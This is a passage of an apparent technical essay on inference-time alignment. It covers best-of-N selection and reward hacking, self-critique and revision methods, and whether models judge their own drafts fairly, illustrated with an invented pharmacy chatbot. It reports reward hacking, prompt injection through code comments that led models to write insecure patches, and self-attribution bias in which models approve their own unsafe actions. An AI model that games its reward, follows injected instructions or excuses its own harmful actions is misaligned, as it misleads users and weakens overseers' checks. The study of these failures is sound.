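Random error in the scores isn't enough to explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold score on average, though the gain would be smaller than it seemed. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must take some other form. The confident wrong draft is an example, because the reward model's error is largest where its score is highest.

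Their data did not give a clean rule for how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. With M comparisons and a divergence of K, the achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. The rule closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, both for best-of-N and for another way of optimising the score.

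A builder can increase the number of drafts, N, as the preference data grows, but should expect little improvement from it. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and this raises the achievable improvement by only about 40 per cent. Drawing more drafts than the data can support adds risk and no benefit.

### Choosing less greedily

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) formally defines reward hacking for any selection method with a setting, such as N, that increases both the average proxy score and the divergence as it is raised. Reward hacking occurs if raising the setting past some threshold makes true quality lower than it was at the threshold, even though the proxy score and the divergence keep rising. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions,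 where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

They also prove that, under certain conditions which best-of-N meets, true quality has at most one turning point as the setting increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise then fall, or fall then rise. A builder who finds a peak therefore need not search for a second, higher one. The theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it does not mean that every filter will suffer from reward hacking.

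One remedy they study is soft best-of-N, which picks a draft at random but favours higher scores. A draft with score s gets a weight of e^(λs), and its probability of being sent is that weight divided by the total of all the weights. If three drafts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and λ = 5, their probabilities are about 60, 37 and 3 per cent. With λ = 0 the system ignores the scores, and with a very large λ it behaves like ordinary best-of-N. The 3 per cent chance matters if the third draft scored low because it contains a dangerous dose, so the pharmacy would have to remove drafts that break a hard limit before applying this rule.

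Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm, HedgeTune, for choosing λ or N. It takes a sample of drafts with both proxy scores and true scores, then finds the setting at which true quality stops rising. The true scores can come from a stronger and more expensive judge, and the builder needs them only once, for calibration. In one test, they made the proxy misleading for the top 5 per cent of 60,000 drafts. Once N reached about 50, a well-chosen λ gave an expected true score about 10 per cent higher than ordinary best-of-N.

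Another of their methods, best-of-Poisson, picks the number of drafts at random for each request. It comes very close to the best possible trade-off between proxy score and divergence, and has only one setting to tune. But it can still over-optimise the proxy score, so it needs the same calibration.

### Is best-of-N good enough?

Two theoretical papers reach opposite conclusions about best-of-N. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that it is suboptimal even with the best choice of N. They judge a method by the expected true reward of the answers it sends, and they assume that the reward model's squared error is small when averaged over the generator's ordinary drafts.

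A small average error can still include serious mistakes on a few drafts. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the average squared error is 0.0001. The error could be 0.1 on one draft in 100 or 1 on one draft in 10,000, with no error on the rest in either case. No value of N, the number of drafts, works well, because a larger N makes the system more likely to find these misjudged drafts and a smaller N makes it more likely to miss the best ones. If ε is the square root of the average squared error, best-of-N's shortfall can be on the order of ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves about ε. With ε = 0.01, that is 0.046 against 0.01, ignoring constants.

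Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which uses the scores of N drafts to calculate a cut-off and gives no weight to drafts below it. Above the cut-off, a draft's weight rises linearly with its score, and the method accepts the draft with a probability proportional to that weight. A separate setting, β, controls how closely the result stays to the generator's normal behaviour. For a fixed β, the guaranteed level of quality does not fall as N grows. Huang and colleagues also show that the exponential weights used in soft best-of-N can miss the best achievable rate however the builder tunes them.

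In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the new method had a smaller advantage over best-of-N than their theory suggests. With 8,192 drafts per question from the small model Phi-3-Mini and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6 per cent compared with unfiltered answers, while the new method raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and the new method by 12.4 per cent. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues suspect the differences were small because answers were either right or wrong, a case where their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal.

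Sriraman and Block replied in March 2026 with *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They judge a method by win rate, the share of comparisons in which its answer beats one from the generator, and measure the reward model's error by how often it picks the wrong winner between two ordinary drafts. This error measure is closer to how developers train reward models, and multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

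| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | High expected true reward | High win rate |
| How they measure the reward model's error | Average squared error of its scores | How often it picks the wrong winner |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Suboptimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-N with too large an N | Reward hacking | Reward hacking |
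| Right-or-wrong answers | Near-optimal with the best N | Near-optimal with the best N |

The papers' mathematical results are therefore compatible, but the papers differ on which measure of success matters in practice. That depends on what the filter is for. Suppose selection makes 95 answers in 100 slightly better, gaining 1 point each, and makes the other five dangerous, losing 100 points each. The win rate is 95 per cent, but the average answer is about 4 points worse. Win rate is a sensible measure for choosing the clearer of two safe explanations. For dosing advice, the size of the harm matters, so the pharmacy should take the warning from Huang and colleagues seriously.

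Sriraman and Block agree that too many drafts lead to reward hacking. As a remedy, they propose generating N drafts, keeping the top 1/M by score and sending one of these at random. With N = 64 and M = 4, the system would choose among the top 16. In the invented pharmacy example, this method sends the confident wrong answer about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for ordinary best-of-64. Cicero's value filter, which discarded only the worst drafts, worked on a similar principle.

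This variant is free of reward hacking in the sense that its guarantee does not get worse as N grows. The builder still has to choose M, though, and reward hacking returns if M is too large. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain more common where nobody needs to increase N freely. They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can do much worse than their variant when measured by win rate, so neither remedy is best on both measures.

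### Rejecting single reasoning steps

If a long answer goes wrong halfway through, a system that draws whole drafts throws away the good part too. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced Self-Step Rejection, which checks a mathematical solution in pieces of up to 2,048 tokens. The generator writes the next piece, and the checker either keeps it or discards it and has the generator try again from the same point.

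The checker is the generator with a small add-on that the system switches on only for scoring. To train the checker, the researchers had the generator finish partly written solutions up to 16 times each and recorded how often it reached the right answer. They labelled a step as bad if it was the first to bring that success rate clearly below 70 per cent of its starting value. They left later steps unlabelled because their low success rates may only reflect the earlier mistake.

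Three settings control the redrawing:

- The threshold is the score a step needs to pass. The researchers set it so that the checker would reject about 17.8 per cent of steps.
- The system makes at most eight attempts at any one step. If all eight fail, it keeps the one with the highest score.
- It rejects at most 12 steps in a whole solution. After that, it accepts everything.

The researchers tested the method with three generators on 293 competition problems. The table gives average accuracy across five sets of problems and the number of tokens generated relative to a single attempt. For majority vote, the generator wrote eight full solutions and the system took the most common answer.

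| Generator | Single attempt | Self-Step Rejection | Majority vote of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 64.6% (1.21× tokens) | 62.4% (8.11×) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 30.5% (1.40×) | 30.2% (8.06×) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 66.8% (1.28×) | 70.6% (7.34×) |

Rejecting steps at random under the same limits gave Qwen3-14B no improvement, so the gain came from choosing the right steps to reject and not just from extra attempts. The best method that used whole solutions was still 0.5 to 3.8 percentage points more accurate than Self-Step Rejection, depending on the generator, but it needed at least seven times as many tokens as a single attempt.

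With Qwen3-14B, the checker rejected 21 per cent of steps in practice. It reached the limit of eight attempts on only 0.4 per cent of steps and used up all 12 rejections on 3 per cent of problems. A stricter threshold, set to reject 30 per cent, used more tokens and raised accuracy by only 0.1 points. Step length mattered more. With steps of 512 tokens, the method was no better than a single attempt, and with 8,192 tokens it lost about two points.

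These results come from problems whose answers a program can mark, which made the training labels possible. If a model finished a conversation about painkillers 16 times, no program could count how many versions gave good advice. The rule for failed steps would also need to change. Keeping the best of eight rejected steps is reasonable in a maths contest, where a wrong answer is no worse than none, but a pharmacy's model should stop and offer the customer a pharmacist.

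Blockwise best-of-N applies a similar idea to general text. It generates several versions of each block, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. According to Beirami and colleagues, it generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and divergence to ordinary best-of-N, with an N about ten times smaller.

### Constraining tokens as they are written

The smallest step a system can check is a single token. In constrained decoding, a program works out which tokens the rules allow next and sets the probability of all others to zero. The generator then picks from the allowed tokens. This works well for objectives about form, because it can guarantee that an answer follows a data format or contains no digits, and it needs only one draft.

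Constrained decoding can also produce strange text, because it checks only one token ahead. Suppose the generator starts 90 per cent of its answers with "Take" and 10 per cent with "Ask". Only 1 per cent of the "Take" answers obey the rule, while all of the "Ask" answers do. Rejection sampling would send an "Ask" answer 92 per cent of the time, after about nine drafts on average. Constrained decoding allows both first words, so it still starts with "Take" 90 per cent of the time. It then has to force the rest of the sentence into a form that the generator would rarely have produced.

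To avoid this, the system would need the probability and score of every possible continuation before choosing each token. Khalaf and colleagues explain that this is impractical for a language model because the number of continuations grows exponentially with the length of the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible sequences for the next ten tokens. Drawing whole drafts avoids this problem because the system only has to score the few answers the generator wrote.

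Many objectives also can't be applied to an unfinished sentence. A draft that begins "The usual dose is one tablet" may go on to cite the leaflet or to recommend doubling the dose. The pharmacy could use constrained decoding to make every draft name the section of the leaflet it relies on, but a checker must wait for the complete draft to judge whether it reports that section correctly.

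## Having the model critique and revise its draft

Suppose every draft about the painkiller repeats the leaflet's warning but then adds that two tablets a day will be fine. A filter that only chooses among drafts has to reject them all. The system could instead show the generator one of its drafts, ask what is wrong with it, and ask for a corrected version. The new version could keep the warning and drop the sentence about tablets.

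Revision can also spoil a good answer. If instructed to look for dosing advice, the generator might cut the leaflet's warning as well, or replace the whole answer with an apology.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measures this trade-off with two rates. The recovery rate is the share of wrong drafts that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right drafts that it makes wrong. If a share A of first drafts are right, revising all of them changes accuracy by

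(1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

Suppose 95 per cent of the pharmacy's drafts are acceptable and revision repairs 60 per cent of the rest. If revision spoils 2 per cent of the good drafts, the share of acceptable answers rises by 1.1 percentage points. If it spoils 4 per cent, the share falls by 0.8 points. If only 60 per cent of the drafts were acceptable to begin with, revision with the same repair rate and 4 per cent spoilage would raise the share by almost 22 points. Revising every draft is therefore riskier with a good generator than with a poor one.

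### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) described an early general form of the loop. One model writes a draft, gives feedback on it, and uses the feedback to rewrite it. The model repeats the last two steps until the feedback indicates that the answer needs no more changes, up to four rounds. Each rewriting prompt includes the earlier drafts and feedback so the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The method needs no training, but its prompts contain worked examples.

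Those examples show the model how to name the phrase that needs changing and propose a concrete change. Advice to replace a loop with a particular formula is specific enough to act on, unlike "Improve the efficiency of the code." The type of feedback made the most difference in a task that involved reversing the sentiment of a text, where ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none.

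Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks, using GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. This average combines different kinds of measure. On dialogue, GPT-4's scores of 25.4 before revision and 74.6 after are the percentages of comparisons won by the first draft and the revised answer, so they add up to 100. On code optimisation, the share of programs that GPT-4 sped up rose from 27.3 to 36.0 per cent.

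Maths scores barely improved, with GPT-4's rising from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent. ChatGPT's feedback on 94 per cent of the maths answers was "everything looks good". The gain was above 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) retested a task in which the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt for the first draft did not clearly require all of them, but the feedback prompt did. With these prompts, revision raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0 to 61.1 per cent. When Huang and colleagues asked for all the concepts at the start, the first draft covered 81.8 per cent, and revision lowered this to 75.1 per cent. With revision, the task also took seven model calls instead of one. The pharmacy should therefore give the generator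 all three objectives before the first draft, then measure what revision adds.

### How Reflect works

The method in Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Reflect*, puts the objectives in the first prompt. It then uses the same model for every step:

1. The model receives the full list of principles with the user's question and writes a draft.
2. It scores the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle, with 5 meaning that it strongly agrees the draft conforms.
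3. If no score is below a threshold, the system sends the draft unchanged. Bell and colleagues set the threshold at 3.
4. If any score is below the threshold, the model receives the draft, the principles it failed and a worked example. In a single response, it reasons about the problem, writes a critique and then writes a revised answer.

The critique comes before the revision so that the model can use it while rewriting. Skipping the fourth step for drafts that pass saves computation and avoids making good answers worse. A developer can repeat the scoring and revision, but Bell and colleagues used one round in all their experiments, so revised answers were not checked again.

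Suppose the pharmacy's model writes: "The leaflet warns about taking this with blood-pressure tablets and says to speak to a pharmacist first. Until then, two tablets a day will be fine." The model scores this draft 5 for answering the question, 4 for using only the leaflet and 1 for avoiding personal dosing advice. The average is 3.3, but the lowest score is below 3, so the system has the model revise the draft.

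The critique might point out that the second sentence tells this customer how much to take, and recommend deleting it without changing the warning. The revised answer could keep the first sentence and offer to put the customer through to a pharmacist.

If the model had given the draft a 3 for dosing advice, the draft would have gone out unchanged. A revision that removed the warning along with the dose could also go out. The pharmacy could guard against this by scoring the revised answer too and offering a pharmacist if it fails, but it would still rely on the model to judge its own work fairly.

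### What Reflect achieved

Bell and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Mistral 7B on 500 prompts from each of two datasets designed to provoke bad answers. For each dataset, they wrote a list of principles that they believed the models had not been trained to follow. One list had 12 principles, including gentle humour, postcolonial critique and the consequences for seven generations. The other had 10, including references to major events in US history and a preference for local businesses.

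The larger GPT-4.1 judged the answers on the same 1-to-5 scale. Bell and colleagues count a score of 1 or 2 on a principle as a violation. The table shows the average score and the share of judgements that found a violation. The prompt for the first drafts already included the principles.

| Principles | Model | Average score: first draft | Average score: Reflect | Violations: first draft | Violations: Reflect |
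|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | GPT-4.1-mini | 4.55 | 4.65 | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| 12 | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2.90 | 4.16 | 47.3% | 13.3% |
| 12 | Mistral 7B | 4.59 | 4.63 | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| 10 | GPT-4.1-mini | 4.22 | 4.60 | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 10 | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.94 | 4.41 | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| 10 | Mistral 7B | 3.96 | 4.18 | 13.8% | 7.7% |

Reflect reduced violations in every case, even where the average score barely changed. With the 12 principles, GPT-4.1-mini's average rose by only 0.1, but its violations fell from 463 to 207 out of 6,000 judgements. Those judgements covered 500 answers, so as many as 41 per cent of the answers may still have broken at least one principle.

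To check the judge, Bell and colleagues also had 50 people score answers. The judge and the people agreed on whether an answer violated a principle 89 per cent of the time for the 10 principles and 81 per cent for the 12. People agreed with one another about as often. Bell and colleagues suspect, though, that the judge favours answers that mention the principles explicitly.

The scores measure only how well an answer follows the principles, and the published examples show that this is not always the same as how good the answer is. One user asked how to cause psychological harm through online trolling. GPT-4.1-mini's draft already declined to describe any methods, but the model scored it 1 for humour. The revision added a joke comparing a troll to a dinner guest who insists on juggling knives.

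In another example, a student asked about taking notes in lectures. Claude Haiku 3.5 gave its draft a low score for local resources, so it recommended campus learning centres and workshops throughout the revision. The revision also dropped most of the instructions for the note-taking methods and the only historical reference, although history was one of the other principles. A pharmacy's model could similarly fix the tone of an answer but drop a warning.

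Reflect had little effect on factual accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 94.7 per cent without principles and 95.1 per cent with Reflect. On 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, its score fell from 87.6 to 85.8 per cent. The first drafts also scored 85.8 per cent, so the fall came from adding the principles to the prompt.

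These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025 and are several generations old. Stronger models may write drafts that need less revision. Within the GPT-4.1 family, Reflect raised the average score from 4.10 to 4.61 for the smallest model but only from 4.85 to 4.93 for the largest.

### Token cost

Bell and colleagues also compared Reflect with a version of Self-Refine they had adapted to use written principles. They ran both on GPT-4.1-mini, first with the 12 unusual principles and then with three familiar ones: honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness.

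| Method | Tokens, 12 principles | Violations | Tokens, 3 principles | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 742 | 7.7% | 159 | 0.27% |
| Reflect | 3,717 | 3.5% | 591 | 0.20% |
| Adapted Self-Refine, one round | 7,277 | 1.8% | 4,502 | 0.60% |
| Adapted Self-Refine, full | 20,744 | 1.4% | 9,267 | 0.53% |

With the 12 principles, one round of Self-Refine left about half as many violations as Reflect but used about twice the tokens. Bell and colleagues call the two violation rates comparable, but a builder with hard limits to enforce might consider the reduction worth the extra tokens.

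With the three familiar principles, Self-Refine used 28 times as many tokens as a single draft and ended with more violations. This is the result to expect from the harm rate when nearly all the drafts are good, but the numbers are too small to prove it. If there were 500 prompts, as in the main tests, the four rates correspond to 4, 3, 9 and 8 violations in 1,500 judgements.

### Training on the revised answers

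Each revision produces a draft and a revised answer that a developer can use for training, as in Constitutional AI. Bell and colleagues ran Reflect on ordinary chatbot questions and trained GPT-4.1-mini on the results in two ways. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate 1,664 revised answers, and direct preference optimisation to teach it to favour the revised answer over the draft in 1,364 pairs.

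They then tested the models without listing the 12 principles in the prompt. The untrained model scored 1.68 out of 5, the one trained on pairs scored 1.70, and the one trained to imitate revised answers scored 4.60. This supervised fine-tuning therefore scored almost as well as the full Reflect procedure, without the extra tokens for each answer. Listing the principles in the prompt achieved most of the same gain without training, since the untrained model's first drafts averaged 4.55 in the main experiment, where the prompt included them.

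Using the fine-tuned models could make Reflect less effective. Bell and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to copy the form of a good answer and mention principles by name, which made real violations harder to detect in the self-scoring step. A pharmacy that trained its generator this way would need to retest its checker afterwards.

### Correcting reasoning without outside help

The strongest evidence against self-critique comes from reasoning tasks. Huang and colleagues asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. In this setting, known as intrinsic self-correction, the models received no new information and had to decide for themselves whether to change anything.

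Accuracy fell for most models and tests when the models reviewed and revised their answers. On school mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round of review and 89.0 after two, while Llama 2's fell from 62.0 to 36.5 per cent after two rounds. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent. The wrong options in these questions often looked plausible, and the request for a review may have pushed the model to switch to another option. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the review prompt on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and none of them raised accuracy.

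Earlier papers had reported gains because they used the correct answers, which a deployed chatbot does not have, to decide when the model should stop revising. Revision could therefore never turn a right answer into a wrong one. With this method, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same common-sense questions rose to 89.7 per cent.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, might be expected to do better. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed:

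- In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted errors in models' reasoning and let them continue. Every model sometimes recovered, but all except the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.
- *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found only marginal gains from adding self-correction to DeepSeek-V3, and suggested that the model already corrects many errors while answering.
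- Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, gave 34 models 1,000 hard problems in 11 fields and up to five attempts at each. An answer passed only if it met every item on a checklist. Without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5 to 31.3 per cent and GPT-5 from 27.5 to 29.1, while DeepSeek-R1 slipped from 8.1 to 7.9. Law was an exception, with Claude Opus 4.1 gaining 7.8 points.

Zhang's September 2026 study tested 29 models with public weights on reading comprehension, school mathematics and causal inference. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong maths answers but changed 31 right ones to wrong. A smaller reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 gained 6.5 points on the same problems and changed only 4.2 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones.

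Llama 3.1 8B gained the most in mathematics, rising from 17.4 to 43.0 per cent even though revision made 19.1 per cent of its right answers wrong. The starting score is very low for that model on school mathematics, so the second attempt may have partly made up for a poor first prompt or an answer in the wrong format. Token limits may also have distorted the results for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, because about half of its first attempts ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning.

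The wording of the revision prompt also affected accuracy. In tests of five prompts on 11 models answering reading questions, average accuracy fell with every prompt, but least with a neutral request to double-check. Prompts that pushed the model to change its answer introduced more errors than they corrected.

The 2023 finding therefore doesn't apply to every model, but a builder still can't assume that asking a model to check its reasoning will help. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026. The safest approach is to count how many wrong answers the revision corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong, using the particular model, task and prompt.

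Zhang also trained small classifiers to decide from the first answer whether to request a revision. With Qwen2.5-7B on reading questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0. On causal inference, however, the classifier for Qwen3-Coder-30B left accuracy at 56.1 per cent, although revising everything would have raised it to 83.7. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, partly because the records don't show that every classifier was tested on unseen data.

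### Spending the same computation differently

Revision uses computation that could instead be used to generate more answers. *Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026) compared these options on a small model without special training in reasoning. Critique and revision raised the share of correct answers from 47.2 to 50.6 per cent. Generating six answers and taking the most common one was correct 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 56.2 per cent when the model always picked the most probable token. The starting points differ, so the gains of 3.4 and 8.7 points are only roughly comparable, and generating six answers also takes more computation than one revision.

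Huang and colleagues matched the number of answers more closely. They had copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's solutions to school mathematics problems. With nine responses, this debate reached 83.0 per cent accuracy, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2 per cent. Voting works well when answers are numbers or multiple-choice options, but it is harder to apply to explanations, such as an account of a drug interaction.

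Reasoning models also check their work before they finish a draft, often to little effect. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 85 to 95 per cent of such checks in mathematical reasoning only confirmed an earlier result. Harder problems did not reliably lead to more reflection.

The remaining checks still mattered. When Long and colleagues interrupted every recheck with an instruction to move on, the reasoning became 11 to 13 per cent shorter on average, but accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points, depending on the model.

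They then tried suppressing only the checks that were likely to be useless. A small classifier detected when the model was about to recheck its work, and the system looked up the 30 most similar cases in a collection of 10,000 past checks. It interrupted the model only if more than 80 per cent of those cases had been unnecessary. Average accuracy rose by about half a point for two models and fell by 0.9 points for the third. Reasoning was about 8 to 9 per cent shorter, and the largest reduction on any one test was 16.8 per cent. The figure of 20.3 per cent in the paper's abstract matches the result for suppressing every recheck.

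### Why written principles may be easier

To revise a draft, a model has to find a fault and then fix it, and both steps can be easier when the draft breaks a stated rule than when it contains a calculation error. If a rule forbids personal dosing advice, the model can compare the draft with the rule and find a sentence that recommends two tablets a day. To find a calculation error, it may have to redo the calculation, and it may misunderstand the problem in the same way again. Deleting the dosing advice leaves the rest of the answer intact, while an early calculation error can invalidate everything after it.

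Huang and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why self-correction had worked for style and safety in earlier studies. They argued that models can judge whether an answer is inappropriate but struggle to find mistakes in their own reasoning. Self-Refine's results fit this explanation: the method greatly improved tone and readability but barely improved mathematics until an outside source identified the wrong answers.

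Lee and colleagues tested finding faults separately from fixing them. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist for each problem before it revised, without saying which items it had failed, its score rose from 29.5 to 75.8 per cent over five attempts. When they told models exactly which items they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from 18.7 to 98.4 per cent. When models received only half the checklist items as feedback, they fixed the faults those items covered but struggled with the others.

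This suggests that models often fail because they don't know what to fix. It doesn't show that revision is better than a good first prompt, because the models saw the criteria only after their first attempt. Many of the checklists also came from reference answers, so some items may have revealed part of the solution.

Reflect provides better evidence on that point, because critique and revision reduced violations even though its first prompt contained every principle. But Bell and colleagues did not directly compare principles with calculations. Their mathematics scores don't answer the question either, because the critiques concerned matters such as humour and history, and the model was not asked to look for errors in its working.

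A written principle doesn't help if applying it requires knowledge that the model lacks. Tayal and colleagues point out that self-critique can't supply missing information, and that it works less well when the critic has the same blind spots as the generator. The rule "the dose must be correct" does little to help a model that has misremembered the dose. The pharmacy should include the leaflet in the critique prompt so that the model can compare the draft with it. Such outside evidence, including test results for code, gives the model something reliable to check the draft against, although it can still misidentify the cause of an error and fix the wrong thing.

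## Whether a model judges its own drafts fairly

Reflect and Self-Refine both use the model that wrote a draft to judge it, and LaMDA rated its own drafts in 2022. This is practical because the model already has the customer's messages, the leaflet and its instructions in its context, so the developer doesn't have to decide which of these to pass to a separate checker.

The check also takes little compute, as it did for LaMDA. The software keeps its intermediate results for each token in a key–value (KV) cache, and the model can reuse them to answer a follow-up question such as "Did that answer give personal dosing advice?" If the conversation and leaflet come to 6,000 tokens, a separate checker has to process all of them before it can answer.

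Self-judgement should also improve with each new generator, because a model with more knowledge of medicines can use it to check a draft. A separate classifier stays the same until someone retrains or replaces it.

BELLS, a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, gives some reason for optimism. In early 2025 its developers asked models whether requests were harmful, and also gave them the requests to answer. Models often answered requests they could identify as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdict conflicted with its behaviour on about 30 per cent of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than half. These figures also include refusals of requests the model had classified as harmless, so they are not rates of dangerous answers.

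The models' ability to recognise harm did not reliably stop them from answering. A system could have withheld some of those answers by asking separately whether the request was harmful and acting on the verdict. The BELLS verdicts were about requests rather than drafts, however, and judging a draft is harder if the model has to find its own mistake.

### Errors that the writer and the judge share

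A model that recalls the wrong dose when writing a draft will probably also approve that dose when checking it. A check therefore helps only to the extent that the model makes different mistakes when judging than when writing.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied how fairly models judge their own answers in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, which covers 37 models and nine sets of problems. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a generator is right 60 per cent of the time and 75 per cent of the answers that pass the check are right, the gain is 15 points. This is how much accuracy could rise if the generator redrew answers until one passed, with no limit on attempts. A builder can estimate it from one round of labelled verdicts.

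The gain from checking was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family. More accurate models were better judges overall, but they were also more likely to accept a wrong answer that they or a closely related model had written. Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models gain little from further checking because they already check themselves while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of outputs from Qwen3 and 73 per cent from DeepSeek's models, compared with 1 to 2 per cent from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

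Hiding who wrote a draft from the model checking it doesn't remove errors that the writer and checker share. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, gave six small open models questions about medical images and had each model check its own answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0 per cent of their own wrong answers.

Each model then judged wrong answers from all six models without being told which one had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, Jin and colleagues found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the judge had written it. A model that accepted half of other models' errors would therefore accept about 70 to 90 per cent of its own comparable errors.

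Having the model solve the problem again without seeing its first answer did not help much either. When the first answer was wrong, the new one matched or was compatible with it 79.0 per cent of the time.

A narrower question worked better. When the two answers disagreed, the system asked the model about the detail in the image that would decide between them, without showing it either answer. This withdrew 23.9 per cent of the mistaken acceptances, but also 12.1 per cent of the correct ones. The pharmacy could similarly ask "What maximum daily dose does the leaflet give?" in a separate conversation and compare the reply with the draft. The exact rates may not carry over, since medical images are unusually difficult for these models.

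*Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 generators with 15 checkers and found that stronger generators' errors were harder to catch. Weak models often contradict themselves, while strong ones tend to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the two best checkers in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking difficult mathematics step by step, but it was worse at spotting errors in its own responses than in other models'. A new model will therefore judge its own drafts better only if its ability to find errors improves faster than its errors become harder to find.

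### Self-attribution bias

A model may also approve an error that it would have recognised in another setting. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, kept the code or action under review the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and compared three arrangements:

- **Fresh context:** the user's message in a new conversation contains the code, and the model rates it.
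- **Same turn:** the model writes the code and rates it in a single reply.
- **Previous turn:** the code appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

The researchers tested judgements of correctness on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. The model wrote a patch (a proposed change to the code) and rated how likely it was to be correct. SWE-bench's own tests then showed whether the patch worked. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common.

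They measured the ratings by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with a tie counting as half. Random ratings score 0.5, and ratings that place every working patch above every broken one score 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the developer's choice of threshold. The table shows the results for GPT-5 rating its own patches.

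| Where GPT-5 sees its patch | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |

Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, and a stricter threshold can't fully correct for that. Suppose the pharmacy's checker judges ten bad drafts in a fresh context and scores them 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8. If a draft needs 7 to pass, the checker catches nine. If judging them in the original conversation adds two points to each score, it catches only six. Raising the threshold to 9 would catch nine again, but it would also block good drafts that score 7 or 8.

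The bias also affected decisions about safety. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in code files with instructions to write insecure code, an attack called prompt injection. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the instructions, so approving any of them was a mistake. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation implied that the model had written it.

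In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the disclosure of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the conversation presented the disclosure as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

Telling a model who wrote the code had little effect. In a fresh context, its average rating out of ten usually stayed within half a point whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author. The bias came from the structure of the conversation, so a developer can't remove it by changing "your answer" to "this answer" in a follow-up question.

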